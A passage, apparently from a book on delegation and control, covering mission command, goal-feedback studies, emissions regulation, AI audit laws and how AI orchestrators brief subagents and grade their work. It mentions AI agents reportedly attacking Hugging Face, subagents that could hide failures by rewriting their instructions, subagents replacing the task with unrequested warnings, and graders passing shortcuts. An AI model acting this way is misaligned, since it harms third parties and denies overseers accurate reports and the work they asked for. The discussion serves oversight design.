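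Shattuck had suggested a more direct exercise, in which a unit repeats his experiment on itself. The commander and subordinates record their responses to the same unexpected event, then watch the tapes together and work out where their reasoning differed. This at least trains what his study measured.

### Goals and feedback in the laboratory and the office

Psychologists have run more controlled tests of whether a goal affects performance without feedback, using tasks with countable output. In 1983 Albert Bandura and Daniel Cervone had people work an exercise machine by pushing and pulling two levers. They gave some people only a goal, which was to increase their effort by 40 percent from the start, and told others only that they had improved by 24 percent so far, a figure the experimenters had fixed in advance. The rest received both the goal and the feedback, or neither.

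The people with both a goal and feedback increased their effort more than twice as much as any other group. A goal alone, or feedback alone, had no clear effect. Among the people with both, those who worked hardest were dissatisfied with falling short and confident that they could reach the goal.

A control loop would behave in much the same way, because it needs both a target and a reading. The participants were also closing a gap that the experimenters had made up, much as a thermostat responds to the heat from a lamp beside its thermometer.

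Miriam Erez had found something similar in 1977. Her participants did a clerical task, comparing columns of numbers, and set themselves goals for a second round. Half of them learned how they had done in the first round. Goals and later performance correlated at 0.60 in that half and at 0.01 in the other. Erez called feedback a necessary condition for goals to affect performance.

Feedback is necessary for goals to work only if it includes what people can see for themselves. A man stacking boxes can see the stack, so a goal may well help him even if his boss never comments on his progress. With that qualification, later studies mostly support the claim. Mitchell Neubert's 1998 meta-analysis found that people with goals and feedback outperformed people with goals alone by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Benjamin Harkin and colleagues (2016) pooled 138 experiments in which some people were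 prompted to monitor their progress. The prompting improved goal attainment by 0.4 of a standard deviation, and it worked better when people wrote their progress down or made it public.

Feedback can also do harm. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996) pooled 607 comparisons and found that feedback improved performance by about 0.4 of a standard deviation on average, but worsened it in more than a third of the comparisons. They suggested that feedback does harm when it draws attention away from the task and toward the person. For example, telling people they are 16 percent short helps them decide what to do next, but telling them they are a disappointment doesn't, even if both are accurate.

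In nearly all these experiments, the information went to the person doing the work and didn't help a superior decide whether to change the target. The tasks were also simple enough that nobody could misunderstand the goal. The experiments therefore support one part of mission command, that people need to see how they are doing, but have little bearing on Shattuck's problem.

In management by objectives, which Peter Drucker popularized in 1954, a manager agrees on objectives with his superior, chooses how to pursue them, and measures his own performance against them. Drucker insisted that the measurements should go to the manager himself, and warned against using them to control him from above.

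Robert Rodgers and John Hunter (1991) gathered 70 studies of management by objectives and found that productivity rose in 68. The average gain was 56 percent where top management was strongly committed to the program and 6 percent where commitment was low. They concluded that a program has to start with top management.

The count of 68 out of 70 may be inflated, because organizations tend to write up their successes. Many of these studies also compared a firm only with its own past, so a growing market or new machinery could account for some of the gain. Success may also produce commitment, rather than the reverse, since executives find it easier to stay enthusiastic about a program that is working. Jack Kondrasuk reviewed 185 studies in 1981 and found that the more rigorous designs gave less favorable results. People can also learn to improve a measured result without achieving what the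 firm wanted. Management by objectives probably helps on average, but 56 percent is a poor guide to what a typical firm should expect.

### When to spell out the method

The U.S. Army's manual recommends tighter control when several units must coordinate closely in a short time. Its examples are obstacle breaches, helicopter landings, and river crossings, so the brigade commander at Hollen has some excuse for controlling his captain closely. The same operation can need both tight and loose control. In a helicopter assault, the flight and landing require exact timing, but orders for the ground fighting afterwards need much less detail.

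Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956 shows the risk of too little coordination. General Moshe Dayan gave his commanders an objective and a line of advance, and told them to reach the Suez Canal within 48 hours without asking for more men or vehicles. On one occasion, one brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the emphasis on improvisation and the lack of firm control. His orders stated the goal clearly but left out how the brigades depended on each other.

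A lack of training is another reason to give detailed orders. Mission command needs subordinates who are able and willing to use their judgment, and Ryan adds that they also need the authority to do so and information to guide them. A large war uses up trained people quickly, so these conditions become harder to meet just when communications are worst. A new officer who doesn't know how long a company takes to move five kilometers may be safer with a timetable.

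Sometimes the superior cares about the method. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, pressed the head of the navy on what its ships would do when they met a Soviet vessel. The navy knew how to run a blockade, but President Kennedy wanted this one to send Moscow a signal and leave it time to back down, so how a ship was stopped could matter more than whether it was stopped. A commander can partly handle such cases by writing constraints into the order, but he can do this only for the sensitive points he foresees, and in a crisis he may want to decide each one as it comes up.

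The argument for stating intent is that plans often don't fit the situation. Shattuck and Woods cite an earlier study, which Woods worked on, of technicians who repaired equipment with the help of an expert system, a program that guided them through the steps. In 78 percent of the cases, the correct path differed from the one the system's designers had planned. Studies of nuclear power plants found that some operators kept following the rules after circumstances had changed, while others improvised without knowing enough to do it well. Detailed orders encourage the first error, and stating intent without giving enough background encourages the second, as happened with the captain who went to the ford.

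When a plan collapses completely, even rough guidance can be more useful than detailed instructions. In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their planned landing sites. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found, cut communication lines and blocked roads. Some German reports put their strength at ten times the real number. The army's manual presents this as a success for initiative, and the paratroopers could not have followed a timetable after such a landing. But examples in manuals are selected for their good outcomes, and the confusion that helped the paratroopers here might have badly hurt them against an enemy who had counted them correctly.

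Commanders have a reason to avoid stating intent, even where the case for it is strong. Under American doctrine they can delegate authority but not responsibility, so a superior is also responsible for a captain's mistake. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, General Stephen Townsend, who then ran the army's training and doctrine, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice differed from what the doctrine promised. A captain whose commander has overruled his judgment twice will probably wait for instructions the third time, even if the manual requires him to act.

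## How does a regulator steer an industry by setting standards?

A regulator steers a factory's managers mostly by setting a standard and making it expensive to ignore. Unlike a general, who can usually assume that his officers want to win, a regulator may be dealing with owners who would rather go on polluting. It also doesn't choose or train the factory's managers.

In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin described regulation as a control system with three parts: setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. These correspond to the target, the sensor and the action in a control loop, which fails if any of them is missing. On a road, they could be the speed limit, the camera and the fine. Without cameras, nobody knows who is speeding, and drivers caught on film have little reason to slow down if they aren't fined.

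The driver also has her own control loop, since she watches the speedometer and eases off the pedal. This resembles cascade control, except that the driver already has a target, to arrive on time. The speed limit works because the fine makes speeding a worse way to get what she wants.

### Equipment, results or management

Suppose a regulator wants to protect factory workers from solvent fumes. It could require every factory to install a particular extractor fan. It could limit the concentration of solvent in the air and leave the method to the factory. Or it could require the factory to find out where fumes escape, write a plan for dealing with them, and keep records showing that it follows the plan.

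In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call these technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation. The names "equipment standard", "result standard" and "management standard" are easier to tell apart. An equipment standard applies to what a firm does, a result standard to the outcome, and a management standard to how the firm plans.

An equipment standard leaves the factory little to decide. A factory that installs the required fan has complied even if the fan is useless in its building, so it has no reason to look for something better. A result standard is full criterial delegation because the factory can choose how to meet it, whether by switching to water-based paint, sealing its tanks or buying a fan.

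Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends mainly on how alike the firms are and how cheaply the government can measure the result:

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Result is cheap to measure | Equipment or result standard | Result standard |
| Result is costly to measure | Equipment standard | Management standard |

A regulator can sometimes measure results indirectly, for example by calculating a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns instead of putting a sensor in the chimney. But for many risks, such as a rare explosion, there is no practical way to measure the result before the harm occurs.

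Meat safety is one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples of management standards. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at each stage of production and identify the points where they could control them. The plant sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides how often to check it and what to do when something goes wrong.

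The regulator thus requires firms to build control loops but lets them set even the targets. It can inspect the plans and records and take its own samples, though a plant can start using its plan without prior approval.

A firm may not plan unless it is required to. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, planning costs a firm $150,000 and has a one in ten chance of revealing a change that saves it $1 million. Planning is therefore worth only $100,000 on average, so the firm won't do it voluntarily. If the law requires planning, one firm in ten will find the saving and adopt it without further pressure. The requirement still costs each firm $50,000 on average, so the public benefit has to be worth more than that. Massachusetts requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans, roughly on the theory that firms will adopt the savings they find. When the safer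 method costs a firm money, the regulator also has to check that the firm carries out its plan.

### Two plants under one limit

A uniform standard costs more than it needs to when firms differ. Suppose two plants share a valley that can tolerate 10 tonnes of emissions a day. Emitting saves each plant the cost of cleaning up. In thousands of dollars a day, emitting x tonnes is worth 10x − x²/2 to plant A, and emitting y tonnes is worth 8y − y²/2 to plant B. The next small amount is worth 10 − x per tonne to A and 8 − y per tonne to B, so each further tonne is worth less than the one before.

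Without regulation, A emits 10 tonnes and B emits 8. If the regulator limits each plant to 5 tonnes, the emissions are worth 37.5 to A and 27.5 to B, or 65 in total. But A would gain more from emitting slightly more than B would lose from emitting less by the same amount.

The regulator could instead charge a price for each tonne. Each plant then emits until the next bit is worth no more than the price. At a price of 4, A emits 6 tonnes and B emits 4, which keeps to the limit of 10 and is worth 42 + 24 = 66. (The payments move money from the plants to the government, so they don't count as a loss here.)

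The regulator can find the price of 4 without knowing either formula. It starts at zero, measures total emissions, and raises the price each round by a quarter of the excess over 10. It could also search by adjusting each plant's limit. It starts both limits at 5 and asks each plant how much being allowed to emit slightly more would be worth to it. It then takes a quarter of the difference between the two answers off the limit of the plant with the lower answer and adds it to the other plant's limit.

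| Round | Price | Emissions of A and B | Total | Limits for A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 and 8 | 18 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 and 6 | 14 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 and 5 | 12 | 5.75 and 4.25 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 and 4.5 | 11 | 5.875 and 4.125 | 10 |
| Eventually | 4 | 6 and 4 | 10 | 6 and 4 | 10 |

Both searches end at the same place, but the total exceeds the cap in every round before that when the regulator searches by price, and never does when it sets limits. Starting with too high a price avoids this. From a price of 8, the total rises from 2 to 6, 8 and 9, which are all under the cap. But the plants then have to cut far more than necessary at first, and first-round emissions are worth only 18 instead of 66.

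The size of the step matters too. If the regulator adjusted the price by the whole excess each time, the price would alternate between 0 and 8 forever. Adjusting it by half the excess would reach 4 in one step, but to choose that fraction the regulator would have to know how strongly the plants respond to prices.

These problems matter because the regulator has to try prices out on the real industry. Findeisen (1978), in *Hierarchical Control Systems*, distinguishes dividing up a calculation to save effort from controlling a running system, where the models are inadequate and the controller must not violate any vital constraint. A total of 18 tonnes is only an early guess in a calculation, but when the regulator tries prices on the real industry, people in the valley breathe those 18 tonnes. Findeisen, Bailey and colleagues (1980), in *Control and Coordination in Hierarchical Systems*, add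 that a real constraint may not appear in the model at all. For example, emissions within limits that add up to 10 can still poison the valley on a day without wind.

The two methods also need different information. The regulator only has to measure total emissions to adjust the price, though it needs each plant's emissions to bill it. The regulator has to know what emissions are worth to each plant to adjust the limits, and a plant that exaggerates that value gets a higher limit.

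Tradeable permits avoid both the breach and the questions. Suppose the regulator gives each plant five one-tonne permits and lets them trade. A sixth tonne is worth 4.5 to A, and B loses 3.5 by giving up its fifth. If A buys one permit from B for 4, each gains 0.5, and A emits 6 tonnes while B emits 4. The total never exceeds 10 tonnes, as long as the regulator can check that neither plant emits more than its permits allow. The United States has used permits like these for sulphur dioxide from power stations since 1995.

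### Weitzman's formula

With full information, the regulator could set either the right price or the right limits, and the outcome would be the same. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which it should choose if it has to decide before it knows what emissions will be worth to the firms. In simplified notation, his answer is

Δ = σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

Δ is the average advantage of a price over a cap, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value of emitting the next tonne. As emissions rise, that value falls at rate c, and the harm done by the next tonne rises at rate b. A price is better than a cap if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

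For the two plants together, c is 0.5, because they share each extra tonne. Suppose the next tonne does 4 units of harm when the total is 10, and changes in fuel costs are equally likely to raise or lower the value of every tonne by 1, so σ² is 1. At a fixed price of 4, the plants emit either 12 tonnes or 8. Under a cap with trading, they emit 10 either way, and the value of the next tonne is 5 or 3. The formula gives Δ = 1 − 2b, so the price is better by 0.8 if the harm of the next tonne rises by 0.1 with each tonne emitted, and the cap is better by 3 if it rises by 2.

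An unexpected change affects the amount of pollution under a price, and the cost of keeping pollution down under a cap. If a few extra tonnes would kill the fish in a river, the regulator should fix the amount. Carbon dioxide is closer to the opposite case, because its harm depends on what has built up over many decades, which one year's excess changes little.

Weitzman's basic formula assumes that errors about the firms' costs are unrelated to errors about the harm, and that the regulator can't revise its choice after discovering its errors. A slightly wrong price matters less if the regulator can change it every month.

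### Leaking walls and clean test results

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a result-based code in the early 1990s. The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage, but didn't specify how. Builders put up many houses with small eaves or none, and with plaster-finished sheets fixed directly to the frame, leaving no gap for water to drain. Many of the frames were untreated pine, which other rules by then allowed, so they rotted when rain got in through cracks and badly sealed windows.

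In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a range from 22,000 to 89,000. It put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

Inspectors couldn't see the result that the code required, because a new wall that will leak in four years looks like one that will stay dry for fifty. By the time the damp shows, the builder's company may no longer exist. Private certifiers could also approve buildings, and they competed for work from the builders whose houses they checked. The government later ended private certification, introduced licensing for builders, and tightened the official guidance on drainage gaps and treated timber. After these changes it relied less on the result, in line with Coglianese and Lazer's table for cases where the result is hard to measure.

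The result-based code wasn't the only cause, though. Vancouver also had a wave of leaking apartment buildings in the same period, under a more prescriptive code. Wet climates, fashionable designs and careless building can lead to leaks under either kind of standard.

Volkswagen's diesel cars violated an exact American limit on nitrogen oxides, 0.07 grams per mile. Regulators checked compliance in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The company admitted in 2015 that it had put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide, including nearly half a million in the United States.

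The regulators measured emissions precisely, but not during ordinary driving on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to test three diesel cars on the road. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and Volkswagen confessed after officials threatened not to approve its next year's diesels. The regime had therefore failed at gathering information. Once the regulators had that information, they could change the company's behaviour quickly.

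(Why people satisfy a measure without doing what it was for is a more general problem, which comes up later.)

Coglianese's *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) advises governments to look closely at how they will enforce a result standard before choosing one. In New Zealand, inspectors could not observe the result in time. In the Volkswagen case, a way to observe it existed and wasn't very expensive, but the official test didn't use it.

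### Standards for AI, one layer at a time

A regulator can set a criterion and leave others to complete it, as the European Union's AI Act (2024) does. The Act applies strict duties to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Their providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, use suitable data, allow for human oversight, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these duties are management standards. The accuracy requirement is a result standard, but the Act doesn't specify how accurate a system must be.

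The European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the details in *harmonised standards*. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. A provider may ignore the standard but must then show compliance another way. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider also assesses compliance itself.

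The delegation therefore runs from the legislature to the Commission, then to the standards bodies, and then to the provider, which may set further criteria for its engineers. A delay at any level holds up the levels below. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

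California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria for *independent verification organizations*, auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An applicant has to describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The law doesn't set a required level of safety for AI models, so the auditors largely choose the criteria for judging them.

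SB 813 explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. The main incentive to hire one is that if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the exact meaning is unclear. In Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin's terms, SB 813 helps set up information gathering and leaves changing behaviour mostly to the courts.

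Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Originally, the state would have designated private bodies to certify models, and certification would have given the developer a defence against liability. A later draft weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the enacted law has neither. Such protection would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also to look for a lenient certifier.

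The definition of an audit also changed between drafts. A covered audit was once a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the enacted law, it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. This change replaces a result standard with a management standard, which fits Coglianese and Lazer's conditions well because AI developers change their technology quickly and nobody has a cheap way to measure the chance of a rare disaster. However, a developer with excellent paperwork could pass such an audit with a dangerous model unless the auditor also tests the model.

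The agency originally had until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, moved the deadline to May 1, 2027. The order also set a December 1, 2027, deadline for the registry of AI auditors that a companion law, AB 1405, requires. From 2029, unregistered auditors may not conduct covered audits in California.

The order also asked for recommendations on stricter rules, and the state released them in November 2026. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would make baseline safety standards mandatory for large developers. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings, and officials could order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. These measures would supply the parts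 of the loop that SB 813 leaves out. But the recommendations aren't binding, and the legislature doesn't return until December 7.

### How superior is the regulator?

Benson-Tilsen lists regulated industries among his examples of cybernetic control, which requires the regulator to be mostly superior to the industry. The regulator is clearly superior in legal force. Under the AI Act, for example, a large provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

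It is usually inferior in knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms can generally work out how to achieve a public goal more easily than the government can, but have no motive to spend money on it or to reveal what they know. A result standard makes this ignorance tolerable, because the regulator doesn't have to know how to clean the exhaust if it can measure what comes out. It does have to know what result to ask for and whether it got it. (Whether authority can last without knowledge is a question for later.)

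For advanced AI, it is uncertain whether regulators will even have access to the models they regulate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in the UK's rules. Auditors that need a company's permission have to worry about losing it. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

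SB 813 lets companies pay the auditors who assess them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. That rules out a bonus for a good report, but auditors may still hope that a good report will get them hired again, which is probably the bigger problem. The November recommendations suggest that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies.

An experiment by Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) provides good evidence for this kind of approach. It covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. For about half the plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their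 readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would do alone. The rechecks were also possible only because anyone with the right instrument can measure particles again. Two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous, which would make a lenient report much harder to catch.

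Industries can influence the target as well as the reading. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. They may also care about the form regulation takes, as the two plants illustrate. At a price of 4, A pays 24 and keeps 18, while B pays 16 and keeps 8. Under equal limits, A keeps 37.5 and B keeps 27.5. Both would therefore lobby for the limits, even though the price produces more total value. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1975 that polluting firms have this kind of reason to prefer direct controls to taxes. Free permits avoid the conflict because they leave both plants slightly better off than the limits would.

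Firms can influence standards more directly by helping to write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee drafting the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. This may be innocent, since they know how the systems work. California's law requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts, presumably for the same reason. But firms that help to set their own goals are less clearly subordinate to the regulator.

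In the scheme Turchin and his colleagues proposed, the controlled system can affect the controller only by changing the controller's picture of it. Lobbying that just supplies information, even slanted information, fits this scheme, but a campaign donation doesn't, because it changes what the controller wants. An industry that can change what its regulator wants also has some control over the regulator.

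A regulator can check firms' claims more easily when the firms compete. If plant B claims that nobody can get below 5 tonnes, the regulator can disprove it by pointing to a similar plant that manages 4, without understanding the process at either one. West Virginia's researchers hadn't set out to catch Volkswagen, but the BMW in their test mostly met the limit on real roads, which showed that a diesel car could.

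## How do AI agents set goals for subagents?

An AI agent that delegates part of its job to another agent usually does so in writing, as an officer does. These agents are language models that work in a loop, choosing an action such as a web search, reading the result and then choosing the next action. The agent that assigns the task is often called the *orchestrator*, and the one that receives it is the subagent. The captain at Hollen could fill gaps in his orders from his training and his knowledge of his commander, but a subagent often starts up for a single task and stops when it is done, so its brief contains nearly all the information it has about that particular job.

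### How much to leave open

Long before language models could follow such briefs, *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) classified delegation by criteria including how fully the superior specifies the task, whether the subordinate may pass it on, and who checks the result.

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a follow-up by Falcone and Castelfranchi, treats a task as an action paired with its result. Delegating one also delegates the other, though a superior who delegates a result may not know which actions will produce it. In *closed delegation*, the superior specifies the task completely and the subordinate only carries it out. In *open delegation*, the superior leaves something out, and in the extreme case names only the result. "Run this search and return the first ten links" is closed and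 "find out why exports fell" is open, but most tasks are somewhere in between.

The superior often has to leave the method open because, as with Ashby's air-conditioners, it depends on local information that only the subordinate will have. The subordinate may know nothing about the rest of the plan. They can then carry out a plan that nobody knows in full, which makes mistakes hard to trace.

The superior can check the result itself, leave the check to the subordinate, give it to a third agent, or skip it. This decision is separate from how much of the method the superior specifies, so a superior can leave the method entirely open and still check the result strictly. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that trust should be divided in the same way, since a superior may trust an agent to find a good plan but not to judge its own work.

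They also distinguish how far a subordinate departs from a request in order to be helpful. Suppose an orchestrator asks for a table of a firm's sales over five years, taken from its press releases:

| Level of help | What the subordinate does | With the sales table |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the superior asked | Makes the table from the press releases |
| Overhelp | More than the superior asked | Adds the firm's profits |
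| Critical help | Gets the result another way | Uses the audited accounts, because the press releases skip a year |
| Critical overhelp | Both of these | Uses the audited accounts and adds profits |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the superior overlooked, in place of the task | Returns no table, and warns that the firm is under investigation for inventing sales |

All the departures in this table would probably help the orchestrator. But a subagent that can make them is less predictable, and it can cause problems even when it is trying to help. For example, if another subagent is comparing press releases across ten firms, a column from audited accounts spoils the comparison. Falcone and Castelfranchi call such clashes collaborative conflicts, and do not consider subordinates that have goals of their own.

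### Managers and workers that learn

In the early 1990s, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton built a hierarchy whose members had to learn what their orders meant. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* describes the system, which used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from numerical rewards) to find a goal in a maze. Dayan and Hinton divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, with a manager for each region. A manager can order the level below to go north, south, east or west into a neighboring region, or to search the current one. Only the lowest level moves through the maze.

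The main rule in feudal reinforcement learning, *reward hiding*, is that a manager rewards its worker for meeting the subgoal whether or not this helps the manager with its own task. A worker that misses the subgoal gets no reward, even if its mistake happens to achieve what the manager wanted.

Reward hiding lets each level learn from its own mistakes. Suppose the goal is in the north and an inexperienced manager orders its worker south. The worker goes south, and they don't find the goal. If the worker's reward depended on finding the goal, it would learn not to go south when told to, and would disobey later when south was right. Under reward hiding, the worker is rewarded for obeying, so it learns what "south" means. The manager gets no reward from its own superior, so it learns to stop ordering south from there.

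The rule also supplies far more rewards early on. If only one in fifty of the manager's first orders leads to the goal, a worker that obeys a hundred orders would earn about two rewards if it were rewarded only for reaching the goal, but it earns a hundred if it is rewarded for obeying. The lower levels can therefore become competent before the system as a whole has ever succeeded. Managers update their estimates only when the levels below did as ordered, because otherwise a manager would lower its estimate of an order that was never carried out.

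In a 32-by-32 maze, the hierarchy was at first slower than an ordinary single-level learner because it wasted many moves on senseless orders. Later it became much faster, and the same thing happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They had done little to tune either system and advised caution in interpreting the results. The method is also wasteful when the task never changes, because workers learn to carry out every order a manager might give, including useless ones.

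When a manager and worker learn at the same time, the same subgoal can produce different results over time. Suppose the manager asks for a move of 10 meters east and the clumsy worker moves only 3. The manager's records now show that asking for 10 produces 3. After more practice, the worker moves the full 10 meters, but a manager that relies on the old records will still ask for 10 to get 3. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that the manager can't easily tell whether the results changed because of its own choices or because the worker improved.

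It could throw away the old records, but then it would need much more experience. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, keep the records and correct them. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach targets, sometimes by pushing blocks out of the way. At regular intervals, the upper level asks for a change g in the position of the body and limbs. At each step the lower level receives the reward

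r = −‖s + g − s′‖

where s is the position before the step and s′ the position after it. The reward is zero if the robot is exactly where the upper level wanted it, and falls with distance. (Between orders, a fixed rule adjusts g so that it keeps pointing to the same place.)

Before the upper level learns from an old record, the program replaces the order in it with one that would probably make the current worker do what the old worker did. In the example, the new order is for about 3 meters. The program chooses from ten candidates: the original order, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a simpler method replaces the order with the position the worker actually reached, as if the worker had followed its order perfectly.

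Nachum and colleagues' system learned its tasks in a few million steps, which they equate to a few days of real time. Rewriting the upper level's past goals to match what the lower level did is harmless here, because training the upper level only requires information about what its goals would lead the lower level to do now. But a subagent that rewrote its instructions to match its results would hide its failures.

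Language models learn to follow instructions before they are used as subagents, so they usually understand a brief the first time. But its effect still depends on the model. A developer who replaces a subagent's model has to retest the old briefs, because wording that compensated for the old model's habits may mislead the new one.

### What goes into a brief

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early commercial version of this arrangement. The AI company Anthropic built it to answer research questions with its language model, Claude. The system works in five steps:

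1. The lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it in a separate memory, because it loses text once its working space is full.
2. It splits the question into parts and writes a brief for each. The brief contains an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.
3. Three to five subagents work at once. Each searches, evaluates what it has found and refines its next search.
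4. The lead agent reads their findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it can change its plan or start new subagents.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

Anthropic's engineers also wrote criteria for the lead agent. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so the engineers added rules for matching effort to the task. Under these rules, finding a simple fact calls for one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls (such as searches), a direct comparison for two to four subagents making 10 to 15 each, and complex research for more than ten subagents.

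At first the lead agent's briefs could be as short as this one:

> Research the semiconductor shortage.

In that case, one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others investigated supply chains in 2025. Chin and colleagues distinguish vertical alignment, in which a subgoal fits the goal above it, from horizontal alignment, in which it fits the other subgoals. Any of these searches could have served the user, but the two that overlapped weren't horizontally aligned. Neither subagent could have known this, because its brief didn't mention the other.

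A repaired brief for one of the three might read:

> Find out how the chip shortage affected car production in 2021. The user is deciding how many months of chips a parts factory should keep in stock, so the length of the delays matters more than their causes. Return a table of carmakers showing how many vehicles each failed to build, how long the disruption lasted, and a source for every figure. Prefer company reports and industry statistics to news articles. Leave out 2022 and later, which another agent is covering. You are done when the table has at least five carmakers and you have opened every source. If you haven't managed this after 15 searches, stop, return what you have and list what is missing.

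The sentence about the factory is like a commander's intent. If few carmakers published lost production, the subagent could look for delivery delays, which would help the user just as much. The last paragraph gives the subagent a success test and permission to fail. In slides from UT Austin, a brief about an out-of-date document similarly tells the subagent to stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes.

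Anthropic reports that its multi-agent system did 90.2 percent better than a single agent on an internal test, but delegation may explain only part of the improvement. Its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about 4 times as much. On a separate test of web browsing, the amount of text used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. A fair comparison would let a single agent use nearly four times its usual amount of text. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough text on the problem.

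In the 2025 system, the lead agent could not correct subagents while they worked. It waited for the whole group to finish, so an early misunderstanding lasted until the end of the round. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces a service in which the lead agent can check back with the others partway through. It also mentions Spiral, a writing product whose lead agent runs on Haiku, a small model, and delegates drafting to the larger Opus, so the lead agent's authority comes from its role rather than its size.

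### Deciding when the work is done

The same service lets a developer define success in a *rubric*, a list of criteria. A separate agent, the grader, compares the result with the rubric. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Define outcomes*, recommends criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". If a criterion fails, the grader explains why and the first agent tries again. The loop runs up to three times by default, but the developer can set a different limit of up to 20. If the task and the rubric contradict each other, the loop stops and reports failure.

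The grader starts fresh and doesn't see the writer's reasoning, so the writer can't persuade it to accept a shortcut. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, the developer gives the check to a third agent. *Outcomes*, Anthropic's worked example (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), warns that a grader tends to approve everything unless the rubric makes it produce evidence. If the rubric says "check that the brief covers demand charges" (fees based on a customer's peak use of electricity), the grader can pass any brief that has a paragraph on them. A rubric that asks for a figure in dollars per kilowatt or as a share of operating cost makes the grader find that figure in the brief.

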